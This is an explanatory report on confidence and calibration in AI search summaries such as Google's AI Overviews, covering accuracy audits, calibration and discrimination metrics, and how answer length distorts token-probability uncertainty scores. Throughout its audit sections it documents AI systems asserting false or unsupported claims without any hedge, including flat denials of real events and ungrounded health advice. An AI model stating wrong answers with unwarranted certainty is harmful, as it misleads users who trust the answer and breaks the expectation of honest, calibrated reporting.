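# Confident wrong answers in AI search summaries: calibration and uncertainty in short and long outputs

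## AI search summaries and what calibrated confidence means

An AI search summary is a language model's answer to a search query, usually based on web pages the search engine has just retrieved, and shown above or instead of the links. Google's AI Overviews, which Google began putting at the top of its results page in 2024, are the most widely seen. Google reports that they reach more than 2 billion people, a figure cited in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026).

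When someone asked what year Bob Marley's home became a museum, a Google AI Overview gave 1987. The museum actually opened on 11 May 1986, and the Daily Gleaner reported it the next day. The example comes from *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a New York Times article syndicated in The Star. The reporters followed the Overview's three links. One led to a Facebook page where Marley's daughter Cedella had posted photographs of a visit, with nothing about the opening date. Another led to a travel blog that was vague about the date. The third led to the museum's Wikipedia page, which gave 1986 in one place and 1987 in another.

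The Overview's own sources contained a visible reason for doubt, but according to the article, the Overview simply answered 1987. The only caution was the fine print that Google puts under every Overview, right or wrong: "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses."

### How a summary is made

Most searches do not produce an Overview. Google writes in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) that Overviews appear where they add something to ordinary results and where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". It does not publish the threshold, so Xu and colleagues measured how often Overviews appear by sending Google 55,393 trending US queries in March and April 2026. They got an Overview for 13.7% of the queries, in a sample that was heavy in sports. Questions produced one 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for other queries. The rate was higher for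 questions beginning with "how" (84.3%) than for those beginning with "who" (47.9%), so queries that call for a paragraph triggered Overviews more often than those that call for a name.

*Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's current description of how its systems find pages for an AI answer. The search engine ranks results for the query as usual, checks that they are relevant, and passes snippets from them to the language model. The model may also run related searches, a step Google calls query fan-out. In an example from Google's guide for website owners, a question about how to fix a lawn full of weeds might lead to extra searches such as "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". Fan-out may help explain why 29.8% of the domains that Overviews cited in the Xu sample did not appear on the first page of ordinary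 results for the same query.

The model is a customised version of Gemini, Google's family of language models. Since November 2026 the hardest Overview questions have gone to a version named Gemini 4 Hydrogen, according to Southern (2026), in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*. Whatever the version, a language model writes in the same basic way. It reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its input here is the query together with the retrieved text. From that input it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

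$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the score of token $i$. The system picks one token, either the most probable or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, and appends it to the text. Then the model computes a fresh set of probabilities for the next position, with the new token now part of its input, and so on until it produces a token that marks the end.

Google does not show the probabilities behind the Marley answer, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the text so far is "Bob Marley's home became a museum in 198" and the model treats the last digit as a separate token. It might give 0.50 to "7", 0.48 to "6" and 0.02 to everything else. If the system always takes the most probable token, it prints 1987. If it draws at random according to these probabilities, it prints 1986 almost as often. This is one possible reason why, as The Star notes, the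 same query entered twice within seconds can return one correct answer and one incorrect one (a change in the retrieved pages is another). Whichever year the system prints, it looks the same as it would if the model had given the last digit a probability of 0.99.

According to Google's description, the model then links to pages that support what it has written, which Google calls corroboration. An older document, the patent *Generative summaries for search results*, describes the mechanism in more detail. Google filed for the patent in March 2023 and received it that September, Search Engine Roundtable reported. In the patent, the system compares a portion of the finished summary with a retrieved document and links to the document if it verifies that portion. The patent also allows for sentences that appear in no retrieved document and come from the model's "world knowledge", meaning its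 earlier training. A summary made this way can mix sourced and unsourced statements.

Google then displays the summary above the ordinary listings, with part of longer summaries hidden behind a "Show more" button. The median Overview in the Xu sample had eight links. Google's description of the display covers link icons, source cards and carousels of article titles, all of which show where information came from. The display does not include the token probabilities that the model computed to generate the text.

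Google has at least considered showing something like this. One claim in the 2023 patent covers a method in which the system generates "a confidence measure for a portion" of the summary and displays that portion with one of several annotations, chosen to match the measure. A patent is not evidence that a company has built the feature, and the Marley answer had no such annotation.

### Three meanings of confidence

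Writers on this subject use "confidence" for at least three different quantities, which are easily confused. Google uses the word in two senses in its 2025 document. It promises Overviews only where there is "high confidence" in the response, a judgement the system makes before displaying it. A few pages later, Google acknowledges that AI Mode, its more conversational search feature, may in rare cases "confidently present information that is inaccurate", where "confidently" describes the tone of the answer.

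The formula above gives the model's probability for every token. This is the probability that the token comes next, given the text before it. Whether these probabilities also track how likely a statement is to be true is an empirical question.

Stated confidence is the certainty a model expresses in words or numbers, such as "I am 80% sure". Freiberger (2025), in *Talking about truth with ChatGPT*, asked the chatbot for the capital of Equatorial Guinea and how certain it was. It answered Malabo with 99% certainty, and attributed the missing 1% to the country's plan to move its capital to Ciudad de la Paz. Freiberger first assumed that the 99% was a direct readout of internal probabilities, but ChatGPT replied that it was a qualitative estimate reached by reasoning. A chatbot's account of its own workings is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with how the model generates text. The model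 generates "99%" as tokens, just as it generates "Malabo", and nothing in that process forces the stated number to equal the probability of the answer.

A language model's confidence figure for an answer can be about right even when its account of what else might be true is wrong. Freiberger describes work by Sinead Williamson of Apple and colleagues, who tested 20 recent models and found that they could not summarize in words the whole range of answers to which they gave weight internally. The models produced text in the form of such a summary, but the alternatives it listed were arbitrary. The researchers found fairly simple ways to help, so the failure may not be permanent. Williamson still holds that language models are generally good at judging their confidence in an answer.

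An AI search summary can sound certain to readers without giving a confidence level or claiming to be certain. "Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987" sounds certain because it is a flat statement with no "probably" in it and appears at the top of the page. Google writes that for many queries about health or money, its overviews will tell people when to consult an expert or verify the information. As Google describes it, the subject of the query prompts that advice, so an unreliable answer about a museum would not trigger it.

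These three quantities can differ within a single answer. A model might split its probability almost evenly between two years, state one of them without hedging, and, if asked, report 95% confidence.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a system gives many answers 70% confidence each, and 70% of them are right, it is calibrated at that level. Freiberger points out that calibration is separate from accuracy, because a system can judge its chance of error well or badly however often it is right. Calibration is also a property of many answers together. The Marley answer alone can't show whether 60% confidence in it would have been too high, because a calibrated system is wrong on four in ten of the answers it rates at 60%.

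The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort $n$ answers into $M$ groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving each group a weight equal to its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

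Here $B_m$ is a group, $|B_m|$ the number of answers in it, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ their average confidence. Zero is perfect. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and attaches one of two confidence levels to each answer:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.06 |
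| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08, so confidence differs from accuracy by eight percentage points on average. The system is overconfident in the upper group and slightly underconfident in the lower one. The formula uses absolute gaps so that these two errors cannot cancel. Without the absolute values, the result would be 0.04, half as large. The ECE also depends on how the researcher groups the answers. If all 100 answers were in one group, average confidence would be 78% and accuracy 74%, so the ECE would fall to 0.04.

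ECE does not measure how well confidence scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which would help a reader find the errors. This property is called discrimination, and its usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and random scores would give 0.5 on average. The system in the table has 74 right answers and 26 wrong ones, which make 1,924 pairs. The right answer scores higher in 672 of them and ties in 940, so the AUROC is (672 + 470) / 1,924, or about 0.59. The system's confidence is therefore only a little better than chance at picking out mistakes, although its ECE of 0.08 might seem respectable.

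A system can have a perfect ECE and an AUROC no better than chance. Suppose it attaches "90%" to every answer and is right 90% of the time. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie. Of 100 answers, ten are wrong, and a reader who wants to check those ten can't tell from the scores which they are.

Another system is also right on 90 answers out of 100, and it attaches 95% confidence to 80 of the answers and 70% to the other 20. If 76 of the 80 and 14 of the 20 are right, this system is perfectly calibrated too. But a reader with time to check only 20 answers can choose the 20 with the lower confidence and catch six of the ten errors, while checking a random 20 would catch two on average. The AUROC is 0.72.

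The reverse failure is easier to repair. If a system gave 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one, its figures would be badly miscalibrated but would still separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Anyone with a set of checked answers could then replace the two figures with accurate probabilities. Replacing the figures wouldn't help separate the answers if the system gave 90% to all of them.

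The fine print under AI Overviews is true, but like that constant, it is the same for every answer. If Google replaced it with "about 90% of these are right", it would be close to calibrated on at least one test, since The Star reports that the startup Oumi measured 91% accuracy in February 2026. But the Marley answer would still carry the same line as every correct one.

The discussion so far has treated each answer as a single unit, right or wrong, with one confidence level. Real summaries vary in length, and it is not obvious how length should affect confidence. Someone who asks when the Marley museum opened might get the single word "1986". They might instead get "Bob Marley's home in Kingston became a museum in 1986", which is ten words long but adds no information for a reader who already knows whose home it was and where it stood. Or they might get "It opened 11 May 1986, five years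 after Marley's death", which is also ten words long but adds the day, the month and the time since his death, any of which could be wrong even if the year is right. Should a system's confidence differ between a one-word answer and a ten-word one, and does it differ in the models that write these summaries?

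## How often the summaries are wrong, and how seldom they say so

People outside Google can't see the probabilities behind an AI Overview, but they can ask the search engine questions and count the wrong answers. Several groups have done this since early 2025, either for Overviews or for chatbots that search the web. Most of them did not also count how many of the wrong answers were hedged.

### Questions with one right answer

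The 91% accuracy figure for AI Overviews comes from a test that the New York Times asked Oumi to run. Oumi sells tools for building AI models and has built a model, HallOumi, that checks claims against sources. For the test, Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI that are hard on purpose. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the set, reported that GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50% at the time.

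According to Oumi, a script typed each question into Google, expanded the Overview, took a screenshot, converted it to text and collected the passages that the Overview cited. Oumi used GPT-5 to judge whether the answer was correct, and a newer version of HallOumi to judge whether the passages supported each claim. It ran the test in October 2025, when Gemini 2 handled the hardest questions, and again in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%.

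The Star reports that the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56% over the same period. Of the Gemini 3 Overviews, 39% were both correct and fully supported. An Overview counted as correct if it answered the question correctly, whatever else it added, but it counted as fully supported only if the cited passages backed every claim in it. A longer Overview has more chances to fail the support test, and Oumi does not report whether the Gemini 3 Overviews were longer.

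Ned Adriance, a Google spokesperson, said the study had "serious holes" because the benchmark contains wrong answers and its questions are not what people search for.

The complaint about wrong reference answers has merit, and Google's own researchers had already documented the problem. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found incorrect reference answers and a lot of repetition (119 of the questions ask when various Colombian municipalities were founded). After thinning the set to 1,218 questions, they dropped another 145, or 12%, because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted. That share is probably higher than in the full set, because the thinning favoured questions that leading models got wrong, and a good model will seem to get a question wrong if the reference answer is bad. Still, even a few percent of bad reference answers would matter for a system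 that scores 91%, since some of the missing nine points may be due to OpenAI's mistakes rather than Google's.

Oumi replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's cleaned version are within about three percentage points of each other. But this is partly because the last step in making the cleaned version reversed most of the gain from the cleaning. Haas and colleagues report that dropping doubtful questions and allowing a range for numerical answers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0% to 58.4%. They then removed questions that all the leading models could answer, to keep the test hard, and the score fell to 55.6%, close to the 55.1% it got on the original SimpleQA.

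But bad reference answers can't easily explain the improvement between October and February, since both rounds used the same questions. They also can't explain the Marley error.

The objection about unrepresentative questions is also fair, and it weakens the article's most striking figure, that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million, so the estimate assumes that every search produces an Overview. At the 13.7% rate that Xu and colleagues measured for trending queries, the figure falls to about 7 million. The estimate also assumes that Overviews do as badly on ordinary searches as on SimpleQA. That could make it too high or too low, because SimpleQA questions are more obscure than most searches, but each is meant to have a single settled answer, which many searches lack.

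Another worry, raised in the article itself, is that AI models did the grading. Oumi checked its support judgements by hand on a small sample of 25 accurate Overviews and found error rates of 0% and about 3% for the two kinds of mistake its checker can make. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) tested the public version of HallOumi on 100 statements and found that it agreed with human coders on only 81. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the humans found support that the model had missed. If the newer version errs in the same direction, Overviews are better grounded than Oumi's figures suggest.

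### False claims and ungrounded claims

A claim is false if it does not match the world, and ungrounded if the pages the summary cites do not support it. A claim can be one without being the other. For example, a claim about Thomas Germain, reported in The Star, was false but grounded. Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post saying he had won a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place. A day later, Google named him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited the championship.

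A claim that the cited pages don't support can still be true. One Overview in the sample Xu and colleagues collected stated that tickets for the 2026 Coachella festival were available on AXS, a ticketing site. None of the cited pages mentioned AXS, but the claim may well be true. It could have come from the model's training data, or from a page that the system retrieved but did not cite.

Some claims are both wrong and unsupported by the linked source. When a user asked what year Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, an Overview responded that there was no record of his induction, but it linked to the organisation's website, which lists him as an inductee.

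Xu and colleagues measured grounding only. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split Overviews into single claims, about 13 for each Overview, and to compare every claim with the full text of the cited pages. For 98,020 claims, the results were:

| What the cited pages did | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Stated the claim directly | 84.6% |
| Supported it in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Did not mention it | 7.0% |
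| Contradicted it | 2.7% |
| Disagreed with one another | 1.4% |

The last three rows make up the 11.0% of claims that the study counts as unsupported. Most of these are omissions, which are not evidence that a claim is false. A contradicted claim is more suspect, though the page may be wrong instead. The last row covers 1,367 claims whose sources disagree, as in the Marley example, and the study did not record whether the Overviews mentioned the disagreement. The other 89% of claims are not necessarily true either, since a false claim like Germain's championship would count as supported.

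Even as a measure of grounding, 11.0% is probably too high, because the crawler skipped social media and video sites. About 60% of the omitted or contradicted claims came from Overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Overviews also took temperatures and forecasts from Google's live data, and the numbers had changed by the time the crawler fetched the cited pages, so only 48% of claims in the climate category passed. Human annotators checked 100 of the language model's verdicts and agreed with 98. But the queries were all trending ones, and half were about sports.

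Agnoli and colleagues found much weaker grounding in September 2026, when they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. Google returned an Overview for 96% of them, averaging 283 words. The cited pages supported an estimated 56.7% of the statements that had citations, after a correction for HallOumi's mistakes. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. One Overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, advice that appeared on none of the cited pages.

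For health queries, Xu and colleagues had put the supported share at 94.8%. The gap is too wide to be chance, and several differences in method could contribute to it. Their figure comes from 74 Overviews, all for trending queries, while the HealthBench questions averaged 44 words and some were whole conversations pasted into the search box. Xu and colleagues also accepted support from any page the Overview cited, whereas Agnoli and colleagues checked each statement against the pages attached to it. Oumi was stricter, accepting support only from the cited passages, and found it for 67% of claims, so these rates are hard to interpret without knowing what each study counted as support.

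The health audit is also the only one of the three to examine both grounding and the accuracy of the whole answer. GPT-4.1 graded the Overviews against the physicians' criteria, and they earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. These are shares of points on criteria written for a chatbot's reply to a patient, so the accuracy score does not mean that 46% of the Overviews were wrong. Where the physicians had listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the Overviews made it, a result that is easier to interpret.

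Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between how accurate an Overview was and how well its citations supported it. A reader who confirms that the links support a health Overview therefore learns little about whether its advice is right. On high-risk questions, where a poor answer could do more harm, 17.6% of Overviews cited nothing, compared with 6.4% on low-risk questions.

### How often the answers express doubt

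None of these three audits counted hedges. The results reported in The Star sort Overviews into accurate and inaccurate, with no separate category for declining to answer. Such answers are also hard to grade. Haas and colleagues had an automatic grader mark the same responses ten times, and its grades varied most on a few kinds of response, including those claiming that the information does not exist. The Yo-Yo Ma answer makes this kind of claim. The health audit's accuracy criteria gave credit for hedging where the medical evidence is uncertain, but the score combines this with correctness.

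The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University counted expressions of doubt in answers from chatbots, but not in Overviews. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, the researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, for a total of 1,600 queries. They asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools got more than 60% of the queries wrong, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

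ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles. It signalled a lack of confidence in 15 of its 200 responses and never declined to answer, so at least 119 of the 134 wrong answers (89%) came without a warning. Columbia Journalism Review does not say how many of the 15 were wrong, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT was more likely to hedge when it was wrong. Microsoft's Copilot, by contrast, declined more questions than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok got more articles right than the free versions but also more wrong, mainly because they declined less often.

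These models are nearly two years old, and the companies have since released much stronger ones. The test also used an unusual task, matching an excerpt to its exact source, which a keyword index does well. Some of the publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers, and the researchers ran each query only once. The 60% error rate is therefore a poor guide to how often current tools get ordinary questions wrong. But the task's difficulty hardly excuses the missing warnings, since a well-calibrated system would express the most doubt on hard tasks.

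The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a larger study with the BBC. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and rated 2,709 answers. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Significant sourcing issues (31%) were more common than significant accuracy issues (20%). The broadcasters had a stake in the results, because they told the assistants to use the broadcasters' reporting where possible and then judged how the assistants had handled it.

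The share of answers with significant issues varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The share was also high for the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, at 47%, even though the question called for a single number. The toll had kept changing, and the assistants mixed up older and newer reports.

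The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%. The rate in an earlier BBC study was 3%. On the BBC's questions alone, refusals fell from 13 to one. The EBU also cites NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. NewsGuard found that chatbots' non-response rate fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, as they began to search the web.

A refusal rate is a crude measure of doubt, because an assistant can answer and still say which part is uncertain. A companion toolkit from the EBU lists refusing to answer legitimate news questions and over-confident tone as separate kinds of error. The journalists scored accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorializing and context, but not tone, so the study's evidence of over-confidence consists of examples.

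When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that they had not been, and suggested that the person asking might be thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station after their spacecraft malfunctioned. Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that Francis was the current pope, and gave the date of his death in the same answer. ChatGPT told Spain's RTVE that Marine Le Pen's situation was "a turning point in French politics". This is a judgement and hard to mark as false, but ChatGPT stated it as fact without attributing it to anyone.

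Overviews also contain flat denials like Gemini's. The Star reports that Stephen Punwasi, a Toronto data analyst, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The answer in the Overview was that there were "no credible reports" of his death, directly above a Daily Mail headline about it. Newer chatbots have also been wrong about recent events. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) recounts a Wired test in which some AI platforms gave wildly inaccurate answers about the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A model trained before an event has no record of it, but that is weak evidence that the event didn't happen.

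These audits include only one count of expressed doubt, from February 2025, when ChatGPT expressed doubt in 15 of 200 answers. There is no such count for AI Overviews. Researchers could easily get one by marking each Overview in an accuracy test as hedged or unhedged, and could then compare the error rates of the two groups.

### Comparison with ordinary search

An error rate of 9% might be better or worse than people achieve with a page of links, but no audit here tested this. A test would have to give the same questions to people who see only ordinary search results and count how many reach the right answer. The Tow Center comes closest, but it chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the source in the first three results. Ordinary search therefore succeeded on every article by design, so the gap between it and the chatbots can't be generalised.

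The two academic audits compared sources, not answers. Agnoli and colleagues found that Overviews cited only 44.4% of the pages in the top five ordinary results, and that the pages they cited scored lower than the top five on four of six credibility criteria. In the trending-query sample, Xu and colleagues found the cited websites more credible on average than the first page of results as a whole, but slightly less credible than the first three links. The first three are probably the fairer comparison, since people read mostly from the top.

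Better sources don't necessarily lead to better answers, though. Without an Overview, someone searching for the Marley museum might have opened the same Wikipedia page and still come away with the wrong year, but they would have had a chance to notice that the page contradicts itself.

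## What happens to a model's probabilities as an answer grows from one word to ten

A language model's probabilities are for single tokens. The probability of a whole answer is the product of them:

$$P(y \mid x) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is the answer, $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to token $t$, given the input and the earlier tokens. By the chain rule of probability, the product of $p_1$ through $p_T$ is the probability of the whole answer, called its sequence probability.

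A sequence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. None of these is greater than 1, so an extra token can never raise the product and nearly always lowers it, whether or not the answer is true. Ten tokens at 0.99 each give a product of 0.90, and a hundred give 0.37. The Overviews in the health audit averaged 283 words. At one token per word and 0.99 per token, an Overview of that length would have a sequence probability under 6%, even if every statement in it were true. For this reason, *Confidence over Time* (Mao, Venkat and colleagues, 2026) rejects sequence probability as a confidence score for long reasoning.

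### The same date in one token and in ten

In this version of the Marley museum example, the numbers are again invented, and each word counts as one token. Asked for the year alone, a model gives "1987" a probability of 0.45. If it instead writes "Bob Marley's home in Kingston became a museum in 1987", it again gives the year 0.45 and gives each of the other nine words 0.99. The probability of the whole sentence is $0.45 \times 0.99^9$, or about 0.41. This is slightly lower than the probability of the year alone, although the answer is no more doubtful.

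The usual remedy is length normalisation, which replaces the product with a per-token average. The average is geometric, because probabilities multiply:

$$P_{\text{norm}} = P(y \mid x)^{1/T}$$

*LUMOS* (2026), which traces models' knowledge back to their training data, uses this formula to reduce bias toward shorter or longer answers. But the formula gives the Marley sentence 0.91, twice the score of the year alone. A search engine that flagged every answer scoring below 0.5 would warn readers about "1987" but not about the sentence.

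Two more invented cases show that the trouble is not only with length:

| Answer | Year | Other tokens | Product | Per-token average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1987" alone | 0.45 | none | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Ten tokens, predictable wording | 0.45 | nine at 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| Ten tokens, less predictable wording | 0.95 | nine at 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Fifty tokens, predictable wording | 0.45 | 49 at 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.97 |

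In the third row, the model gives the year a probability close to 1 but spreads its probability over many ways of phrasing the sentence. Both scores therefore rank it below the second row, where the year's probability is close to 50%. Normalisation doesn't correct this because the two sentences have the same length, and taking the tenth root of two numbers doesn't change which is larger.

The averaged score is also no longer a probability. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) points out that such scores do not add up to one over all possible strings. If the model gives 0.43 to "1986" in the same position, the sentence with that year also averages 0.91. Read as probabilities, the two scores would mean that the museum almost certainly opened in 1986 and almost certainly opened in 1987.

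Real text does seem to mix many easy tokens with a few hard ones. *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, reports that most of the uncertainty is in roughly 20% of token positions. At the others, the top candidate often has a probability above 0.9. These figures are for reasoning text, and the share could differ in search summaries.

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, tested the effect of filler. They asked Google's Gemma 4 model 24 short factual questions, such as the colour of snow. Then they repeated each question but inserted a counting sequence (1, 2, 3 and so on) of up to 20,000 tokens into the model's reasoning before the same answer. At every length, they checked that the original answer was still the model's top choice. Although the answer and its correctness stayed the same, summed uncertainty scores kept rising because every filler token added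 a little, and averaged scores moved toward the value of the filler.

Published results conflict on whether averaging helps in practice. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) found that the plain summed score did best even on tasks where answers varied a lot in length, probably because averaging dilutes the few improbable tokens that carry the information. *UMAS* (2026), which scores systems of several cooperating models, also did worse with per-token averages. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) recommends averages for long answers, where raw sequence probabilities become tiny, and reports good results on responses with a mean length of 1,740 tokens. For short answers it recommends raw probabilities, having found that averaging made only minor and inconsistent differences. A ten-word answer is short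 by that standard, so none of the three papers gives much reason to average its token probabilities.

Averaging can also introduce biases. *Under the Influence* (2026), which tests models on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, reports that the summed score favours the shorter sentence, while the averaged score depends on how the model splits words into tokens. In its tests, "himself" was two tokens and the other reflexive pronouns were one. *LBR* (2026) found that in systems that recommend products by generating their titles, averaging favoured products with long titles. Some of these titles contained many tokens with a probability close to 1, which raise the average. The second half of a long title is often easy to predict from the first.

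### One meaning, many wordings

Sequence probability is the probability of one exact string, but an answer can usually be worded in many ways. In an invented example, a model asked for the capital of France gives 0.50 to "Paris", 0.25 to "It's Paris", 0.20 to "The capital of France is Paris", 0.04 to other ways of saying the same thing, and 0.01 to everything else. The most probable string has a probability of only 0.50, although the probabilities of all the correct answers add up to 0.99.

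The bare answer "1987" had a similar sequence probability, 0.45, but most of the remainder went to another year, so that model was unsure of its answer, unlike the model here. A sequence probability of 0.5 may mean that the probability is split between two facts or between two phrasings of one fact, and the two cases can't be distinguished from the number alone.

Researchers call this surface-form competition. One proposed correction divides the probability of each candidate answer by the probability it would have without the question, so that a phrase doesn't score higher just because it is common. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tried a version of this correction on models that answer questions about images. It raised accuracy when the shorter option was right and lowered it when the longer option was right, so average accuracy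 rose only slightly or fell. Dividing by the answer's length had the same effect.

Another method adds up the probabilities of all the strings that share a meaning, which requires sampling several answers and grouping them. TokenSAR, described in *Addressing Pitfalls*, needs only one answer. It removes each token in turn, measures how much the meaning changes, and gives more weight to the tokens whose removal changes it most. In the Marley sentence, removing the year would change the meaning far more than removing "in". If the year got all the weight, the score would return to 0.45, the same as for the one-word answer. *IUQ* (2026) starts from the premise that token-probability methods become less effective as the text gets longer, so it draws short answers out of a long response and scores those instead.

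This assumes that the extra words add no information. If the sentence also gives the day, the month and the time since Marley's death, the chance that every detail is right cannot be higher than the chance that the year is right, so the whole sentence should get a lower score. Sequence probability falls whether the extra words are padding or new facts, but confidence in the answer should fall only when they add a claim that could be wrong.

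### Scores and graders that both track length

A score that falls with answer length might look good in a test that also marks long answers as wrong. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, showed that this happens in practice. They asked four models of about seven billion parameters to answer each question from four datasets, including SimpleQA, in "a single brief but complete sentence". They then computed eight uncertainty scores for the answers and graded the answers in seven ways.

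Many of the usual grading methods compare the answer's words with those of a reference answer. A common one, ROUGE-L F1, finds the longest sequence of words that the two share, in order. It then combines the share of the answer's words in that sequence with the share of the reference's words. Suppose the reference is "1986". The answer "1986" gets a perfect 1. The ten-word sentence "Bob Marley's home in Kingston became a museum in 1986" matches one word of its own ten and one of the reference's one, so it gets

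$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.1 \times 1}{0.1 + 1} \approx 0.18$$

Many studies count an answer as correct if it scores at least 0.5, so they would mark this correct sentence wrong. Its sequence probability is also likely to be lower than that of the bare year. The lower probability would then seem to be a sign of an error, although both numbers are lower only because the sentence is longer.

Random grading mistakes do much less harm. Suppose a grader is right about 90% of the answers it marks correct and 90% of those it marks wrong, and its mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty score. Santilli and colleagues' formula then gives a measured AUROC of 0.74 when the true value is 0.80, and 0.66 when it is 0.70. Both values move toward 0.5, but the better score still ranks higher. If the mistakes and the score both depend on answer length, the measured AUROC can be too high or too low by a different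 amount for each score, which can change their ranking.

To see how much this matters, Santilli and colleagues included two baselines that ignore the model's probabilities and use only the answer's length, in tokens or in characters. Under graders that compare words or use an older kind of neural similarity measure, the length baselines were competitive with uncertainty scores. When a language model did the grading, they came last. Human annotators also marked 450 of the answers, with four annotators per answer, and the language-model grades matched theirs most closely. The human check covered only one of the four models, and all four are small and by now old, but a newer model would not remove the flaw because it lies in the grading method.

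Longer responses can also be more likely to be wrong. Braun and colleagues tested three models that write out their reasoning before they answer, on four benchmarks of factual, scientific and mathematical questions. The number of tokens a model generated predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.686, higher than nine of the twelve uncertainty scores they compared it with. When they compared only responses of similar length, this AUROC fell to 0.524, close to chance, as expected when length barely varies. *UMAS* reports a similar check on its multi-model systems, with a drop from 0.663 to 0.560.

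These results don't contradict those of Santilli and colleagues, because the extra length has different causes. A reasoning model writes more on hard problems, which it also gets wrong more often. The length of a one-sentence answer depends largely on how the model happens to phrase it.

### Subtracting the effect of length

If length is partly noise and partly information, a correction should remove only the noise. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, propose a simple way to do this with straight lines. They first found that averaging had not already solved the problem. When Llama 3.1 8B translated from German to English, uncertainty based on sequence probability rose with the length of the output, with a slope of 0.445. Uncertainty based on perplexity, which is one divided by the per-token average above, had a smaller bias in the opposite direction, falling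 with length with a slope of −0.076.

Their correction starts with a set of outputs from the same model and task. For each output $y$ it needs the uncertainty score $u(y)$ and the length $|y|$, but not whether the output was any good. Ordinary regression fits a line through these points:

$$\hat{u}(y) = \alpha|y| + \beta$$

The line predicts an output's uncertainty score from its length alone. For a new output, the method subtracts this prediction from the actual score to get a corrected score. Suppose the line predicts 2.0 for ten-token answers and 5.0 for forty-token ones. A ten-token answer with a score of 3.0 is corrected to +1.0, which means it is more uncertain than is usual for its length. A forty-token answer with a score of 4.5 is corrected to −0.5. The short answer now ranks as more uncertain than the long one, although its original score was lower.

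This is enough for translation, where the length of the output mostly reflects the length of the original. For tasks where quality really does change with length, Vashurin and colleagues fit a second line, $\hat{q}(y)$, to a set of outputs whose quality they know. The corrected score is then

$$u^{\text{deb}}(y) = u(y) - \hat{u}(y) - \hat{q}(y)$$

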